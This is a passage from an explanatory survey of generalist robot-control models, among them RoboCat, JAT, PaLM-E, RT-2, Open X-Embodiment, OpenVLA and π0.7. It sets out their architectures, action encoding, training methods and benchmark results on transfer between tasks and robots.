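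RoboCat takes a picture of the finished task in place of a demonstration. For "put the apple in the bowl", the user supplies an image of an apple in a bowl, and the network receives this image again at every time step. Goal images make failed attempts usable as training data. If the arm was supposed to lift an apple but pushed it into a corner, the last frame is a correct goal image for what the arm did. The method works only for tasks whose success is visible at the end. The extra images also take up space in the context, and RoboCat's 1,024 tokens cover only about three time steps.

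Bousmalis and colleagues also changed the training loss. Gato learned to predict only text and actions, but RoboCat also predicts the camera image five steps later, which improved its performance. Predicting only the next image would be too easy because consecutive images are nearly the same.

On the benchmark for stacking familiar shapes, the extra robot data made almost no difference. RoboCat succeeded in 80% of attempts, Gato in 78% and a stacking specialist in 79%. The gap was larger for stacking blue on green, where a version of RoboCat trained on fewer tasks reached 88% and Gato reached 60% after fine-tuning on the same 500 demonstrations. The comparison isn't quite even, because Gato had additional simulated examples of the task but had not been trained on this set of objects before fine-tuning.

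Results on the harder tests of generalisation were mixed. Without fine-tuning, the smaller-data version could stack the blue object on the green one with one simulated arm but not with the other, and it succeeded in 0% of attempts on the real robot. It also failed completely, again without fine-tuning, on a new robot with a three-fingered hand. That robot needed 14 numbers per command, while RoboCat's earlier arms needed five or seven.

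After fine-tuning, however, the full RoboCat lifted a gear with the new hand in 56% of attempts with 500 demonstrations and 86% with 1,000. Large vision networks trained on images but not on robots did very poorly with the same demonstrations. RoboCat therefore passed the fifth test, a new embodiment, with the help of fine-tuning, but one task on one new robot is limited evidence. It also had trouble with some new tasks on a familiar arm, fitting wooden shapes into matching holes in only 13% of attempts after 1,000 demonstrations.

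RoboCat gives clearer evidence than Gato that training tasks can help each other. Bousmalis and colleagues found that the full model did better than the one trained on fewer tasks, even on the tasks both had learned. It also adapted faster to related new tasks. For example, practice lifting real fruit and vegetables helped it learn to put fruit in a bowl. All its tasks involve an arm handling objects on a table, so these results fit the pattern from Gato, where the useful data came from similar domains.

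Part of the added data came from RoboCat itself. The team fine-tuned an earlier version on 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations of a new task and let it practise on real robots. A separate network classified each attempt as a success or failure from the camera images. The team then added the new recordings to the training data and trained the next version from scratch. In a small test with three fruit-lifting tasks and blue-on-green stacking, this process worked better on all four than adding only the human demonstrations. The team ran the process once, and people decided when data collection started and stopped.

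### JAT: an open counterpart to Gato

*Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024) describes JAT, a smaller counterpart to Gato. The team released JAT's weights, code and training data, along with the expert agents whose recorded behavior it learned from. JAT has less than a sixth of Gato's parameters and trained for nine days on eight graphics processors. Its tasks cover Atari, BabyAI, Meta-World and the control of simulated bodies, as well as text and image captions. Its language is even poorer than Gato's. For example, it completed "My favorite book is" with "a book by the author of the book".

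JAT compresses each observation into one vector and each action into another, so a time step takes up two positions instead of dozens. For Atari, its context window therefore covers over 19 times as many time steps as Gato's. This compression also makes JAT harder to interpret. A whole game screen enters the Transformer as a single vector, so the Transformer's attention maps can show which time step a head attends to but not which part of the screen.

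Gallouédec and colleagues estimate that JAT matches Gato on Atari, with average scores of 31.1% of expert level for JAT and 30.9% for Gato, but does much worse on Meta-World, with 62.8% against 87.0%. They warn that the figures are only roughly comparable because they had to use their own experts as the standard. JAT also receives no demonstration as a prompt, which may explain part of the Meta-World gap. It never learned the basketball task. The team's hypothesis is that the network could not identify the task from its observations, although it did so in other cases where they expected confusion.

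They also tested a choice that Gato's creators had made without an experiment, which was to leave observations out of the loss. JAT's loss is

L = κ · L_obs + (1 − κ) · L_act

where L_obs measures errors in predicting observations, L_act measures errors in predicting actions, and κ sets the balance. On six tasks, the average score was 94.5% of expert level with κ = 0 and 99.1% with κ = 0.005. At κ = 0.5 the extra goal got in the way. Predicting observations therefore seems to help if it makes up a small part of the loss, which agrees with RoboCat's results. In the original Decision Transformer experiments, Chen and colleagues had found no benefit from it.

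JAT did not settle the question of transfer. It reached 90% of expert level on BabyAI early in training, and Gallouédec and colleagues suspect that training on one level helped with others because the levels are similar, but they did not test this. They wrote that they knew of no work demonstrating transfer between different domains. Gato's apple-gathering task is a partial exception, because earlier training on text and images helped there. That training probably improved how Gato processes images rather than teaching it how to act.

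## PaLM-E and RT-2: language models that plan for robots and then control them

Gato learned language and robot control in the same training run, and its language was poor. In 2023, researchers at Google instead took models already trained on text and images from the web and trained them further on robot data. The first system, PaLM-E, generates plans for a robot. RT-2, which followed later that year, also generates the motor commands.

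### How PaLM-E takes in an image

Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *PaLM-E*, built on PaLM, a Google language model. Because the layers of a language model work only with vectors, they can process an image too, provided that another network turns it into vectors of the same length as those for text tokens. The vector at position i of PaLM-E's input is

xᵢ = γ(wᵢ) if position i holds a text token wᵢ

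xᵢ = φⱼ(Oⱼ)ᵢ if position i belongs to an observation Oⱼ

Here γ is PaLM's look-up table, with a vector for each of its 256,000 tokens. The encoder φⱼ is a network that turns observation Oⱼ into a series of vectors, and the subscript i marks the vector for position i.

The encoder for camera images is a vision Transformer followed by a learned projection that converts its output to the vector length PaLM takes as input. The encoder for state vectors, such as a list of the positions, sizes and colours of the blocks on a table, is a small MLP. A third encoder separates the scene into objects and gives each object its own vectors. The prompt can then number the objects, so a plan can refer to one of two identical red blocks.

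Images can appear anywhere in a sentence. If a user asks what happened between one photograph and another, the vectors for the first photograph come after "between" and those for the second come after "and". During training, the loss covers only the text that PaLM-E should produce in reply.

Like Gato, PaLM-E turns image patches into vectors, but it feeds them into a network that had learned from a great deal of text before it received any robot data. The biggest PaLM-E is also more than 450 times the size of Gato, combining a language model of 540 billion parameters with an image encoder of 22 billion.

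### From a spilled drink to a sponge

Suppose a user tells a robot in a kitchen, "I spilled my drink, can you bring me something to clean it up?" The system then works as follows:

1. PaLM-E receives the request, the current camera image and a list of the steps taken so far, which is empty. It outputs the text "find a sponge".
2. A program passes this step to a low-level policy, a separate network that turns a short instruction and camera images into movements.
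3. When the policy has finished, the program adds the step to the list and the camera supplies a new image. PaLM-E now outputs an instruction to pick up the sponge.
4. The cycle continues with bringing the sponge to the user and putting it down, until PaLM-E outputs "terminate".

Because PaLM-E receives a new image before each step, it can change the plan if the robot drops the sponge.

PaLM-E never outputs a motor command, although people often describe it as a model that moves robots and its own paper's conclusion calls it "able to control different robots". In the kitchen, the low-level policies came from RT-1, an earlier Google Transformer with only 35 million parameters. PaLM-E can use only the skills these policies already have, and nothing in the system blocks a step that they cannot perform. It has to learn from its training data and the prompt which skills are available. A person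 can read the plan, but it may not show why the model chose it.

### What training on other data added

Driess and colleagues tested PaLM-E in three robot domains:

- In a simulation, an arm grasps and stacks cubes. It often has to move one cube out of the way before it can reach another.
- On a real or simulated table, an arm pushes coloured blocks into arrangements. PaLM-E issues an instruction about once a second, and the low-level policy acts on it five times a second.
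- In a real kitchen, a mobile robot fetches things.

Some versions of PaLM-E were trained on one domain alone, and others on a "full mixture" of all three domains plus a large amount of web data. Only 8.9% of the full mixture was robot data. The table compares versions with 12 billion parameters. The kitchen scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both false alarms and missed cases.

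| Test | One domain only | Full mixture | Did the one-domain version start from pretrained networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan how to grasp a cube (320 examples) | 30.6% | 74.1% | Yes |
| Plan how to stack cubes (320 examples) | 32.9% | 74.6% | Yes |
| Sort blocks into corners by colour (10 demonstrations) | 2.5% | 31.3% | No |
| Push together the blocks on one side (10 demonstrations) | 11.3% | 57.5% | No |
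| Kitchen: did the last step fail? | 0.91 | 0.91 | Yes |
| Kitchen: is this skill possible here? | 0.78 | 0.87 | Yes |

The cube tests give the clearest evidence of positive transfer, because the two versions differ only in their training data. But the benefit depends on training scenes being scarce. With all 96,000, the two versions scored within two percentage points of each other.

The block-pushing comparison is less fair. The one-domain version started from random weights, so its low scores reflect both the lack of other training data and the lack of a pretrained language model. The kitchen results suggest that pretraining can matter more than the other training data. At detecting failures, a version trained from random weights on kitchen data scored 0.54. Starting from pretrained networks raised the score to 0.91, and training on the full mixture did not raise it further.

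The cube experiment added web data and other robots' data together, so it can't show whether one robot's data helped another, although Driess and colleagues describe the result as transfer between robots as well as tasks. An encoder that separates objects also achieved as much as the extra data, scoring 82.5% and 76.2% on the two cube tests without any web-scale image data.

PaLM-E handled some situations that were not in its training examples. After training on scenes with three to five cubes, it planned correctly for about 90% of scenes with eight when it received the cubes' positions as state vectors. Without a pretrained language model, the same design got 24.6% of grasping plans and 6.7% of stacking plans right. On the real table, Driess and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM-E on 100 long tasks with a single example of each. It then directed the arm in tasks with new pairs of objects and with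 a toy turtle absent from all the robot data. Driess and colleagues reported no success rate for these demonstrations or for the complete kitchen runs.

PaLM-E therefore passes the first of the five tests, many tasks with one set of weights, and there is some evidence that it passes the second, new objects in a familiar task. The data-efficiency results come close to the third test, a new task after fine-tuning, but they mostly concern tasks that were also in the full training mixture. New combinations of objects are a mild form of the fourth test, a new task without further training, because only the plan was new. PaLM-E was not tested on the fifth, a new embodiment. All its robots appeared in training, and each had its own low-level policies.

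### How much language PaLM-E forgot

Training on images and robot data changes the weights that produced PaLM's language ability. Driess and colleagues compared each PaLM-E with the original PaLM inside it on 21 language benchmarks:

| Size of PaLM-E | Change in generating text | Change in understanding text |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | −87.3% | −15.0% |
| 84 billion | −61.6% | −4.3% |
| 562 billion | −3.8% | +0.4% |

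These are relative changes, so the smallest model lost most of its ability to answer questions in its own words, while the largest lost almost none.

Freezing PaLM's weights and training only the encoders avoids forgetting entirely, but it can make the robot plans worse. In a test of choosing which block to push where, the frozen version was right 20% of the time and the unfrozen version 80%. A model small enough to run quickly on a robot also forgets a lot, and the same problem arose with RT-2.

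### Motor commands written as tokens

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, removed the separate low-level policy by training a vision-language model to output a string of numbers when asked what action the robot should take. One version used PaLI-X, another Google model, with 5 or 55 billion parameters. The other used the 12-billion-parameter PaLM-E, which had previously only written plans, to control the arm directly.

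An action consists of eight numbers. The first indicates whether the attempt is over, the next three move the gripper along three axes, another three rotate it, and the last sets how far it opens. Brohan and colleagues divided the range of each continuous number into 256 equal bins. In one example, the user says "I'm hungry" and RT-2 starts to reach for a chocolate bar with

1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255

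If the movement range were 5 cm in each direction, as for the cup robot in the first section, each bin would cover about 0.4 mm. The fourth number, 136, would then move the gripper about 3 mm along the third axis. (The string that the paper gives as its main illustration, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", is one number short.)

PaLI-X had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so those tokens could represent the bins. PaLM-E did not, so Brohan and colleagues reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to the bins. Neither model needed extra layers, and training uses the ordinary next-token loss. When RT-2 controls a robot, it can output only action tokens.

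The robot data came from 13 robots that Google operated in an office kitchen for 17 months. The recordings cover seven kinds of skill, such as picking up an object, knocking one over and opening a drawer. To limit forgetting, Brohan and colleagues kept web data in every training batch, a method they call co-fine-tuning. Robot data made up about half of the mixture for the PaLI-X version and two thirds for the PaLM-E version.

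The largest RT-2 model was too big to run on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and sent the robot one to three commands a second over the network.

### New concepts, familiar movements

Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials. The RT-1 model in the table learned from the same robot recordings as RT-2 but did not start from a vision-language model. Where there are two numbers, the first is for easier cases and the second for harder ones.

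| Success rate (%) | RT-1 | RT-2, PaLI-X (55 billion) | RT-2, PaLM-E (12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| New objects | 31 / 43 | 70 / 62 | 84 / 76 |
| New backgrounds | 71 / 9 | 96 / 48 | 75 / 71 |
| New surroundings | 26 / 14 | 63 / 35 | 36 / 33 |
| Instructions with symbols | 16 | 82 | 36 |
| Instructions that need reasoning | 16 | 46 | 43 |
| Instructions about people | 20 | 53 | 43 |

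Web knowledge made no difference on the trained tasks. On new objects, backgrounds and surroundings, both versions of RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time on average, compared with 32% for RT-1. The PaLM-E version had a small advantage because its earlier planning data included robot images similar to some of the test scenes, though without motor commands.

Most of the gain came from starting with pretrained weights. A 5-billion-parameter network trained from random weights succeeded in only 9% of these trials, well below the much smaller RT-1. With pretrained weights and further training on robot data alone, it succeeded in 42%. Keeping the web data in the training mixture raised its success rate to 44%, and that of the 55-billion-parameter version from 52% to 63%.

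The instructions in the last three rows include "move apple to 3", "move banana near the sum of two plus one" and "move coke can to Taylor Swift". The robot recordings contained no such targets. Each instruction got only five trials. On the three that named celebrities, the PaLI-X version succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts and RT-1 in 3 of 15.

To move a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, the model must recognise her face, which it learned to do from web data. The robot recordings already included the movement of grasping a can, carrying it and letting go. This is transfer of concepts, because the model applies a familiar movement to a new destination that it recognises from web data. Brohan and colleagues found no sign that web data also enabled transfer of movements, in which the model would produce a motion that no one had demonstrated to it.

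As expected, RT-2 learned no new movements from web images and captions, because these contain no motor commands. It performed poorly at grasping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel, using tools and folding. When asked to find something that could serve as a hammer, a version that first wrote a short plan picked up a rock, which shows that it could choose a tool but not that it could hammer. In a separate block-pushing set-up, a smaller RT-2 found the right object but then mishandled it. It let a pen roll off the table, and it failed with a banana because the arm pushed it at a point far from its centre of mass.

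Web data helped with visual and semantic changes to a task, in Gao and colleagues' terms, but much less with behavioural ones. Brohan and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of skills in the robot data rather than to the method. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Firoozi, Tucker and colleagues, 2023) also lists this limit on physical skills among the field's open challenges.

RT-2 passes the first test and does fairly well on the second. It passes the fourth only for tasks that combine a new concept with a familiar movement. Brohan and colleagues did not try fine-tuning it on a new task or moving it to a new robot.

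### Borrowing skills from another robot

If new movements have to come from robot data, combining recordings from many robots is one way to get more of them. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, giving over a million trajectories from 22 embodiments, from single arms to four-legged robots. The experiments used data from nine robot arms, the only data available at the time.

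To put the data in one format, the researchers selected one camera view per dataset and converted every action to seven numbers that control the gripper's position, rotation and opening. They did not align the robots' coordinate systems, and the numbers are positions in some datasets and speeds in others. The same seven numbers can produce very different motions on two robots, so the network has to infer from the images which motion to expect.

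O'Neill and colleagues trained the RT-1 and RT-2 designs on this mixture, called the results RT-1-X and RT-2-X, and ran 3,600 trials on six robots. On four of five small datasets, RT-1-X beat the method of the laboratory that had collected the data. Its average success rate across the five was 50% higher in relative terms. An RT-1 with the same architecture, trained only on each laboratory's own data, did no better than the original methods, which is good evidence that data from other robots helped.

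Robots with plenty of data of their own gained less:

| Robot and location | RT-1, own data only | RT-1-X | RT-2-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm, Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm, Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

RT-1-X did worse than RT-1 at all three locations. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that its 35 million parameters were too few for so much varied data, and that RT-2-X, with 55 billion, overcame the problem. RT-2-X outperformed RT-1 only at Stanford, although they describe it as the better model in these tests. Even the gain at Stanford may come from its size and web training rather than from other robots' data.

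In their most informative experiment, O'Neill and colleagues tested the Google robot on objects and skills that were missing from its own recordings but present in Bridge, a dataset from the WidowX arm. RT-2, trained on the Google robot's data, succeeded in 27.3% of attempts. RT-2-X, which has the same size and web training, succeeded in 75.8%, but in only 42.8% when trained without Bridge. About two thirds of the improvement depended on recordings from one other arm.

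This is strong evidence of transfer between robots, but weaker evidence that movements transfer, because the score combines tasks with new objects and tasks with new skills. The added data did not help RT-2-X with new objects, backgrounds and surroundings in general, where it scored 61%, compared with 62% for RT-2.

A 5-billion-parameter RT-2-X succeeded in 14.5% of these cross-robot tasks when given only the current image and 44.4% when also given a short history of images. Without web pretraining, it failed every time. Keeping web data in the later training on robot data did not help, although it had helped RT-2. O'Neill and colleagues think this was because RT-2-X's robot data was more varied.

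RT-2-X had trained on both the Google robot and the WidowX arm, so its results do not show that it passed the fifth test, despite the name "Open X-Embodiment". It learned tasks from one robot's data and performed them on the other. This is a variant of the fourth test in which the model has examples of the task, but none on the body it controls. O'Neill and colleagues state that they did not study generalisation to new robots.

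### OpenVLA, a version that anyone can examine

Google did not release RT-2's weights. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters whose weights, training code and data are public, so outside researchers can run the kinds of ablation and patching experiments that Gato's closed weights prevented. A team from Stanford, Berkeley and several other institutions trained the model on 970,000 trajectories from the Open X-Embodiment collection.

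OpenVLA receives one camera image and an instruction. Two pretrained encoders each process the image. SigLIP, which was trained to match images with text, supplies information about what things are, while DINOv2 supplies more precise information about where they are. For each image patch, OpenVLA joins the two encoders' vectors into one, and a small network projects it into the embedding space of the language model Llama 2, which then outputs seven action tokens.

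The tokens work much as they do in RT-2, again replacing the 256 least-used entries in the vocabulary. But the bins cover only the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded movements. Suppose nearly all sideways movements are within 2 cm of zero, but a few recordings contain jumps of 20 cm in either direction. Ignoring these outliers narrows each bin from 1.6 mm to 0.16 mm, so the arm can move more precisely.

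OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than RT-2-X's across 29 tasks on the WidowX arm and the Google robot, although OpenVLA is about an eighth of the size. The two were roughly equal on the Google robot, so the advantage came from the WidowX tasks. OpenVLA was trained on nearly three times as many robot trajectories, with cleaner data, and used different image encoders, so the comparison doesn't show that a smaller language model is better.

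RT-2-X was better at semantic generalisation, which covers unseen target objects, unseen instructions and concepts from the web. The OpenVLA paper attributes this to RT-2-X's larger web training and to its fine-tuning on web and robot data together, whereas OpenVLA was trained on robot data alone after its initial pretraining. OpenVLA did better on "motion generalisation", which here means familiar actions with objects in new positions or orientations, not new kinds of movement. Only two tasks on the WidowX arm tested this, and in later tests OpenVLA often failed when objects moved.

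Unlike the RT-2 and RT-X experiments, the OpenVLA experiments included the third test. The team fine-tuned OpenVLA on seven tasks with a Franka arm, using 10 to 150 demonstrations of each. They compared it with its underlying vision-language model, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations but not trained on the 970,000 robot trajectories used to train OpenVLA. OpenVLA did better, so its earlier robot training helped.

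They also trained Diffusion Policy, a specialised method, from scratch on these demonstrations. It matched or beat OpenVLA on narrow tasks such as putting a carrot in a bowl, and it moved more smoothly. OpenVLA did better when there were several objects and the instruction specified which one to use, and it was the only method to succeed at least half the time on every task. Again, the pretrained model was most useful for connecting words with objects. Several of OpenVLA's training datasets contain recordings from Franka arms, so the arm was not a new embodiment, although the tasks and set-up were new.

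Fine-tuning also takes fairly little compute. OpenVLA succeeded in 69.7% of attempts on a selection of these tasks after full fine-tuning, and in 68.2% after fine-tuning with a method that adjusts only 1.4% as many parameters. The smaller method took 10 to 15 hours on a single data-centre graphics processor.

### What later models have changed

RT-2 and OpenVLA produce an action one token at a time, which is slow. OpenVLA produces about six actions a second on a fast consumer graphics card, while some two-armed robots need 50. *Motion Chain of Thought* (2026) lists the main changes since RT-2, including producing all the numbers of an action in parallel and attaching an action expert that outputs continuous values. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaced OpenVLA's token output layer with a small network that outputs motor commands directly.

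The vision-language models inside robot controllers have also become smaller. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), most now have between 2 and 4 billion parameters, compared with 55 billion in the largest RT-2. The Open X-Embodiment data are still in use, and they were the only source of robot pretraining data for the model that *OpenEAI-Platform* introduces.

These changes made the models faster and cheaper, but they did not close the gap between concepts and movements. *ZimaBlue* (2026) observes that vision-language-action models may identify what to do but often lack an explicit model of how the scene will change when they act. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of untying a shoelace, which such models fail to do unless their robot data includes that skill.

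Brohan and colleagues had suggested videos of people as a source of new skills. Ye and colleagues took up a related idea in DreamZero, which starts from a model that generates video instead of one that describes images. DreamZero predicts the next stretch of video together with the actions that would produce it, so what it has learned about motion can guide the arm. On new tasks and in new surroundings, its average progress through a task was more than twice that of the best vision-language-action models they tested. Adding 12 minutes of video of people, without motor commands, or 20 minutes of video of another robot improved its performance on unseen tasks by a relative 42% or more. It also adapted to a new robot after training on 30 minutes of recordings from it, which is the fifth test with fine-tuning.

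## π0.7 and other robot models of 2026

RT-2 could recognise objects and destinations that it knew only from the web, but it moved only in ways shown in its robot recordings. In April 2026 the US company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.7, a vision-language-action model that can sometimes combine movements from different tasks to do a new one. The company trained it on recordings from many kinds of robot, including failed attempts, along with videos of people doing chores and data from the web (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). The architecture is close to that of the company's earlier models. The main change is that the prompt now describes how fast and how well the robot performed each recorded attempt, as well as what it was doing.

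### From camera images to fifty commands

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters in two connected networks. The larger one started as Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google with 4 billion parameters. It takes in up to four camera views with a few seconds of history, the robot's joint positions and the prompt. The smaller one is an action expert with 860 million parameters, which draws on the larger network's activations through attention and outputs the motor commands.

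RT-2 wrote its commands one token at a time, which would be too slow for π0.7. A robot with two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, needs 14 numbers per command. π0.7 outputs commands in chunks of 50, or 700 numbers for this robot. The model's action expert produces them all together by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them in a few steps until they form a plausible movement. NitroGen, the game-playing agent, produces its gamepad actions in a similar way.

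To train a network by flow matching, engineers take a recorded chunk a and a chunk of random noise ε, and mix them in a random proportion τ between 0 and 1:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

The network receives x and τ and learns to output the direction from the noise to the recording, a − ε. Suppose one number in the recording is 3, for a movement of 3 cm to the right, and the noise is −1. The direction is then 4. When π0.7 controls a robot, it takes five steps and adds a fifth of the predicted direction each time. If the prediction stays at 4, the number goes from −1 to −0.2, 0.6, 1.4, 2.2 and 3.

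This procedure helps when there are several good ways to move. Suppose half the demonstrators moved the gripper 5 cm to the left to get around a cup and half moved it 5 cm to the right. A network trained to make a single prediction with the smallest squared error would output the average, which is 0, and the gripper would hit the cup. With flow matching, noise that starts on the left tends to drift towards the left-hand route and noise that starts on the right towards the right-hand route, so the robot takes one of the two.

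Most of the robots receive 50 commands a second, so a chunk of 50 commands covers one second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before it switches to a new chunk based on newer images. Computing a chunk takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds, depending on how much the prompt contains, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds in training so that successive chunks would join smoothly.

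The two networks learn from different losses. The vision-language model uses the ordinary next-token loss to learn to predict a compressed, tokenised version of the commands, and the action expert's errors do not change the vision-language model's weights. But the action expert still depends on the vision-language model, because it gets all its information about the scene and the instruction from that model's activations.

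### A prompt for peeling vegetables

Ai and colleagues give an example of a full prompt:

| Part | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal images | Up to three pictures | How the scene should look a few seconds from now, from each camera |
| Task | peel vegetables | The whole job |
| Subtask | pick up the peeler | The current step |
| Speed | 8000 | How many time steps the whole attempt takes, to the nearest 500 |
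| Quality | 5 | A score from 1 to 5 for the whole attempt |
| Mistake | false | Whether the robot is making an error in this part of the attempt |
| Control mode | joint | Whether the commands set joint angles or the position of the gripper |

"Speed" is a duration, so a lower number means a faster attempt. At 50 steps a second, 8,000 steps take 2 minutes and 40 seconds.

During training, the program reads the duration from the recording, while people score the quality and mark the mistakes. If the robot dropped the peeler and then picked it up, the mistake label would be "true" for the first part and could still be "false" for later parts. The goal image is usually a real frame from later in the same recording.

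When the robot works on its own, none of this information exists yet, so the system has to supply it:

1. A second model with the same architecture chooses the next subtask, or a person states it.
2. An image generator with 14 billion parameters, which Ai and colleagues call a world model, receives the current camera images and the subtask and draws the goal images. It draws new ones when the subtask changes or after four seconds.
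3. The program sets quality to 5 and mistake to "false", and requests a duration shorter than about 85% of the recorded attempts at that task.

The goal images can show details that are hard to put into words, such as how the gripper should hold a handle. They also let the robot use what the image generator learned from web pictures and videos of people. But they make training almost too easy, because the network only has to work out which movement connects two pictures. Ai and colleagues therefore included them in only a quarter of the training examples. They also left out other parts of the prompt at random, so π0.7 can work with an incomplete prompt.

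### Asking for a good attempt again

π0.7 revives the central idea of Decision Transformer, which was to train on good and bad attempts, label them, and then ask for a good one. It learns by behaviour cloning, with a quality score where Decision Transformer had a return-to-go. The score does not count down during the attempt, and a person assigns it instead of a reward function. That could reduce the problem of luck, since a rater can give a low score to a clumsy attempt that happened to succeed.

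For some difficult tasks, Ai and colleagues also strengthen the labels' influence, using a technique from image generation called classifier-free guidance. The action expert predicts a direction with the labels (v₁) and without them (v₀), and the program exaggerates the difference:

v = v₁ + β(v₁ − v₀)

They used values of β between 1.3 and 2.2. If the labels change a direction from 5 to 6, guidance with β = 2.2 changes it to 8.2 instead.

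The effect is easiest to see in the earlier example in which action A wins 90% of the time and action B 10%, but a network asked for a win picks each half the time because the recorded player mostly chose B. In the ideal case, guidance makes the probability of an action proportional to

β₀(a) · P(win | a)^(1+β)

where β₀(a) is how often the recorded player chose it. With β = 1.3, the network would pick A about 95% of the time. Guidance would not help with a gamble that is the only way to get the requested result, and in practice it only approximates this formula.

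Omori and colleagues had found that training on only the best attempts works about as well as Decision Transformer, so π0.7 might not need the bad attempts. Ai and colleagues tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained networks from scratch on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and all of them, both with and without the labels. Adding the worse demonstrations could reduce performance without labels, but with labels performance kept improving as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell.

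This test directly compares filtering with labelling, and it favours labelling, as the Atari results for Multi-Game Decision Transformer did. But it covers only one kind of chore, and labelling requires someone to score all the recordings.

A related experiment tested π0.7 on making espresso, building a cardboard box and two kinds of laundry folding. The company had trained a specialist model for each task with reinforcement learning, and π0.7's training data included recordings of the specialists' attempts. Without fine-tuning, π0.7 matched the specialists' success rates, and it built more boxes and folded more loads of varied laundry per hour than they did. When Ai and colleagues removed the labels or the recordings of robots working on their own, π0.7 did worse on all four tasks, especially in speed. Part of its skill therefore comes from distillation, which critics of Gato had considered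 a limit of that system. All four tasks were in the training data, so the experiment tested skill rather than transfer.

### New rooms and reversed habits

Ai and colleagues first tested generalisation in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow a series of three to six instructions, such as to tidy objects, open furniture or wipe up spills. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than its predecessors π0.5 and π0.6.

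The rooms were new, but the training set is so large that it is hard to tell how new the instructions were. Ai and colleagues therefore wrote some unusual ones. All three models could follow "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 did better when asked for the object one would use to eat soup, or for the fruit on the largest plate. Goal images improved its results further.

A robot can also appear to follow instructions when it is really repeating what it always did in similar scenes. If every training recording of a dirty table shows the robot putting dishes in a bin for washing-up and rubbish in the trash, a network can do well while ignoring the words. Ai and colleagues tested for this by reversing two habits:

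- *Clearing a table.* The robot had to put seven dishes and utensils in the trash and five pieces of rubbish in the washing-up bin.
- *Moving food.* The recordings showed food going from the fridge to the microwave, and the robot had to take it from the microwave to the fridge.

π0.7 did much better than the earlier models on both. For the second, it needed the goal images. The image generator could draw food in a fridge because it had learned from the web as well as from robots, and π0.7 could then move towards that picture. In Gao and colleagues' terms, the change to the instruction is semantic, but it is also behavioural because the robot has to carry out familiar steps in a different order.

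### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

Ai and colleagues next tested robots on tasks for which all the recordings came from other robots. When several kinds of robot had demonstrated a task, such as setting a table, the older models transferred well too. The gap between models grew as the robots' bodies became less alike. In one task, putting shirts in a paper bag, the demonstrations came from a small two-armed robot that held the bag open with one arm and filled it with the other. The test robot had a single, much larger arm. Controlled by π0.7, it reached in from above without holding the bag, and did far better than with π0.5 or π0.6.

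Their hardest test of this kind was folding a T-shirt. Most of the folding recordings came from the small two-armed robot, and none came from the test robot, a pair of UR5e industrial arms. The UR5e arms are longer and heavier, stand at the sides of the table and are hard to control precisely.

For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators folded shirts with the UR5e arms by remote control. They had an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded shirts with these arms. Each made three attempts without a warm-up.

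| | Success rate | Average progress through the task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with goal images | 80% | 85.6% |
| Human operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |

Thirty attempts cannot give exactly 80.6% (24 successes would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%), so the paper's count must be slightly off. With so few attempts, the human success rate is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction. π0.7 did about as well as an expert on a first try, and people would probably improve with practice on a few more shirts.

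π0.7 also changed its grip. Operators of the small robot usually tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, while π0.7 grasped it from straight above, which suits the larger arms better. It therefore did more than replay the recorded motion. It may have learned the vertical grasp from other tasks with the same arms, because they were not a new embodiment. The company's own account, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), lists the paired UR5e among the least represented robots in the training data, but it was there. As with RT-2-X and the Google robot, the task and the body were both familiar and only their combination was new. The evidence that movements transfer is much stronger here, however, because folding cloth requires a series of precise grasps and not just recognition of an object.

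### New tasks and the need for coaching

π0.7 could do some short tasks zero-shot, though Ai and colleagues had collected no recordings of them on any robot. These included pressing down the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, wiping a pair of headphones and spinning a desk fan. The model could be prompted with a written instruction or a generated goal image, and it did about equally well with either. Across the experiments, it succeeded in about 60 to 80% of attempts at unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot, and often in more than 90% of attempts at tasks from its training data.

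More varied training data improved performance on these short tasks. Ai and colleagues trained one version without the 20% of the robot data that covered the widest range of tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first did considerably worse than both the second and the full model. The two reduced versions had the same amount of data, so the difference between them came from which data was removed. Variety had a similar effect in the game experiments that Luo and colleagues describe.

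π0.7 struggled with longer tasks. When someone told it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it completed only part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through steps such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". Coaching also worked for emptying an air fryer and for toasting a bagel, which included turning the oven's knob and fetching a plate from a cupboard. The earlier models did very poorly with the same coaching because they often failed to follow individual instructions.

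Ai and colleagues then used the coaching sessions to train the model that chooses the subtasks. Across five tasks, the robot did about as well with this model as it had with a live coach. Nobody had to steer the arms to record demonstrations. The model learned which instruction should come next, and π0.7 could already make the movements. PaLM-E divides the work in a similar way.

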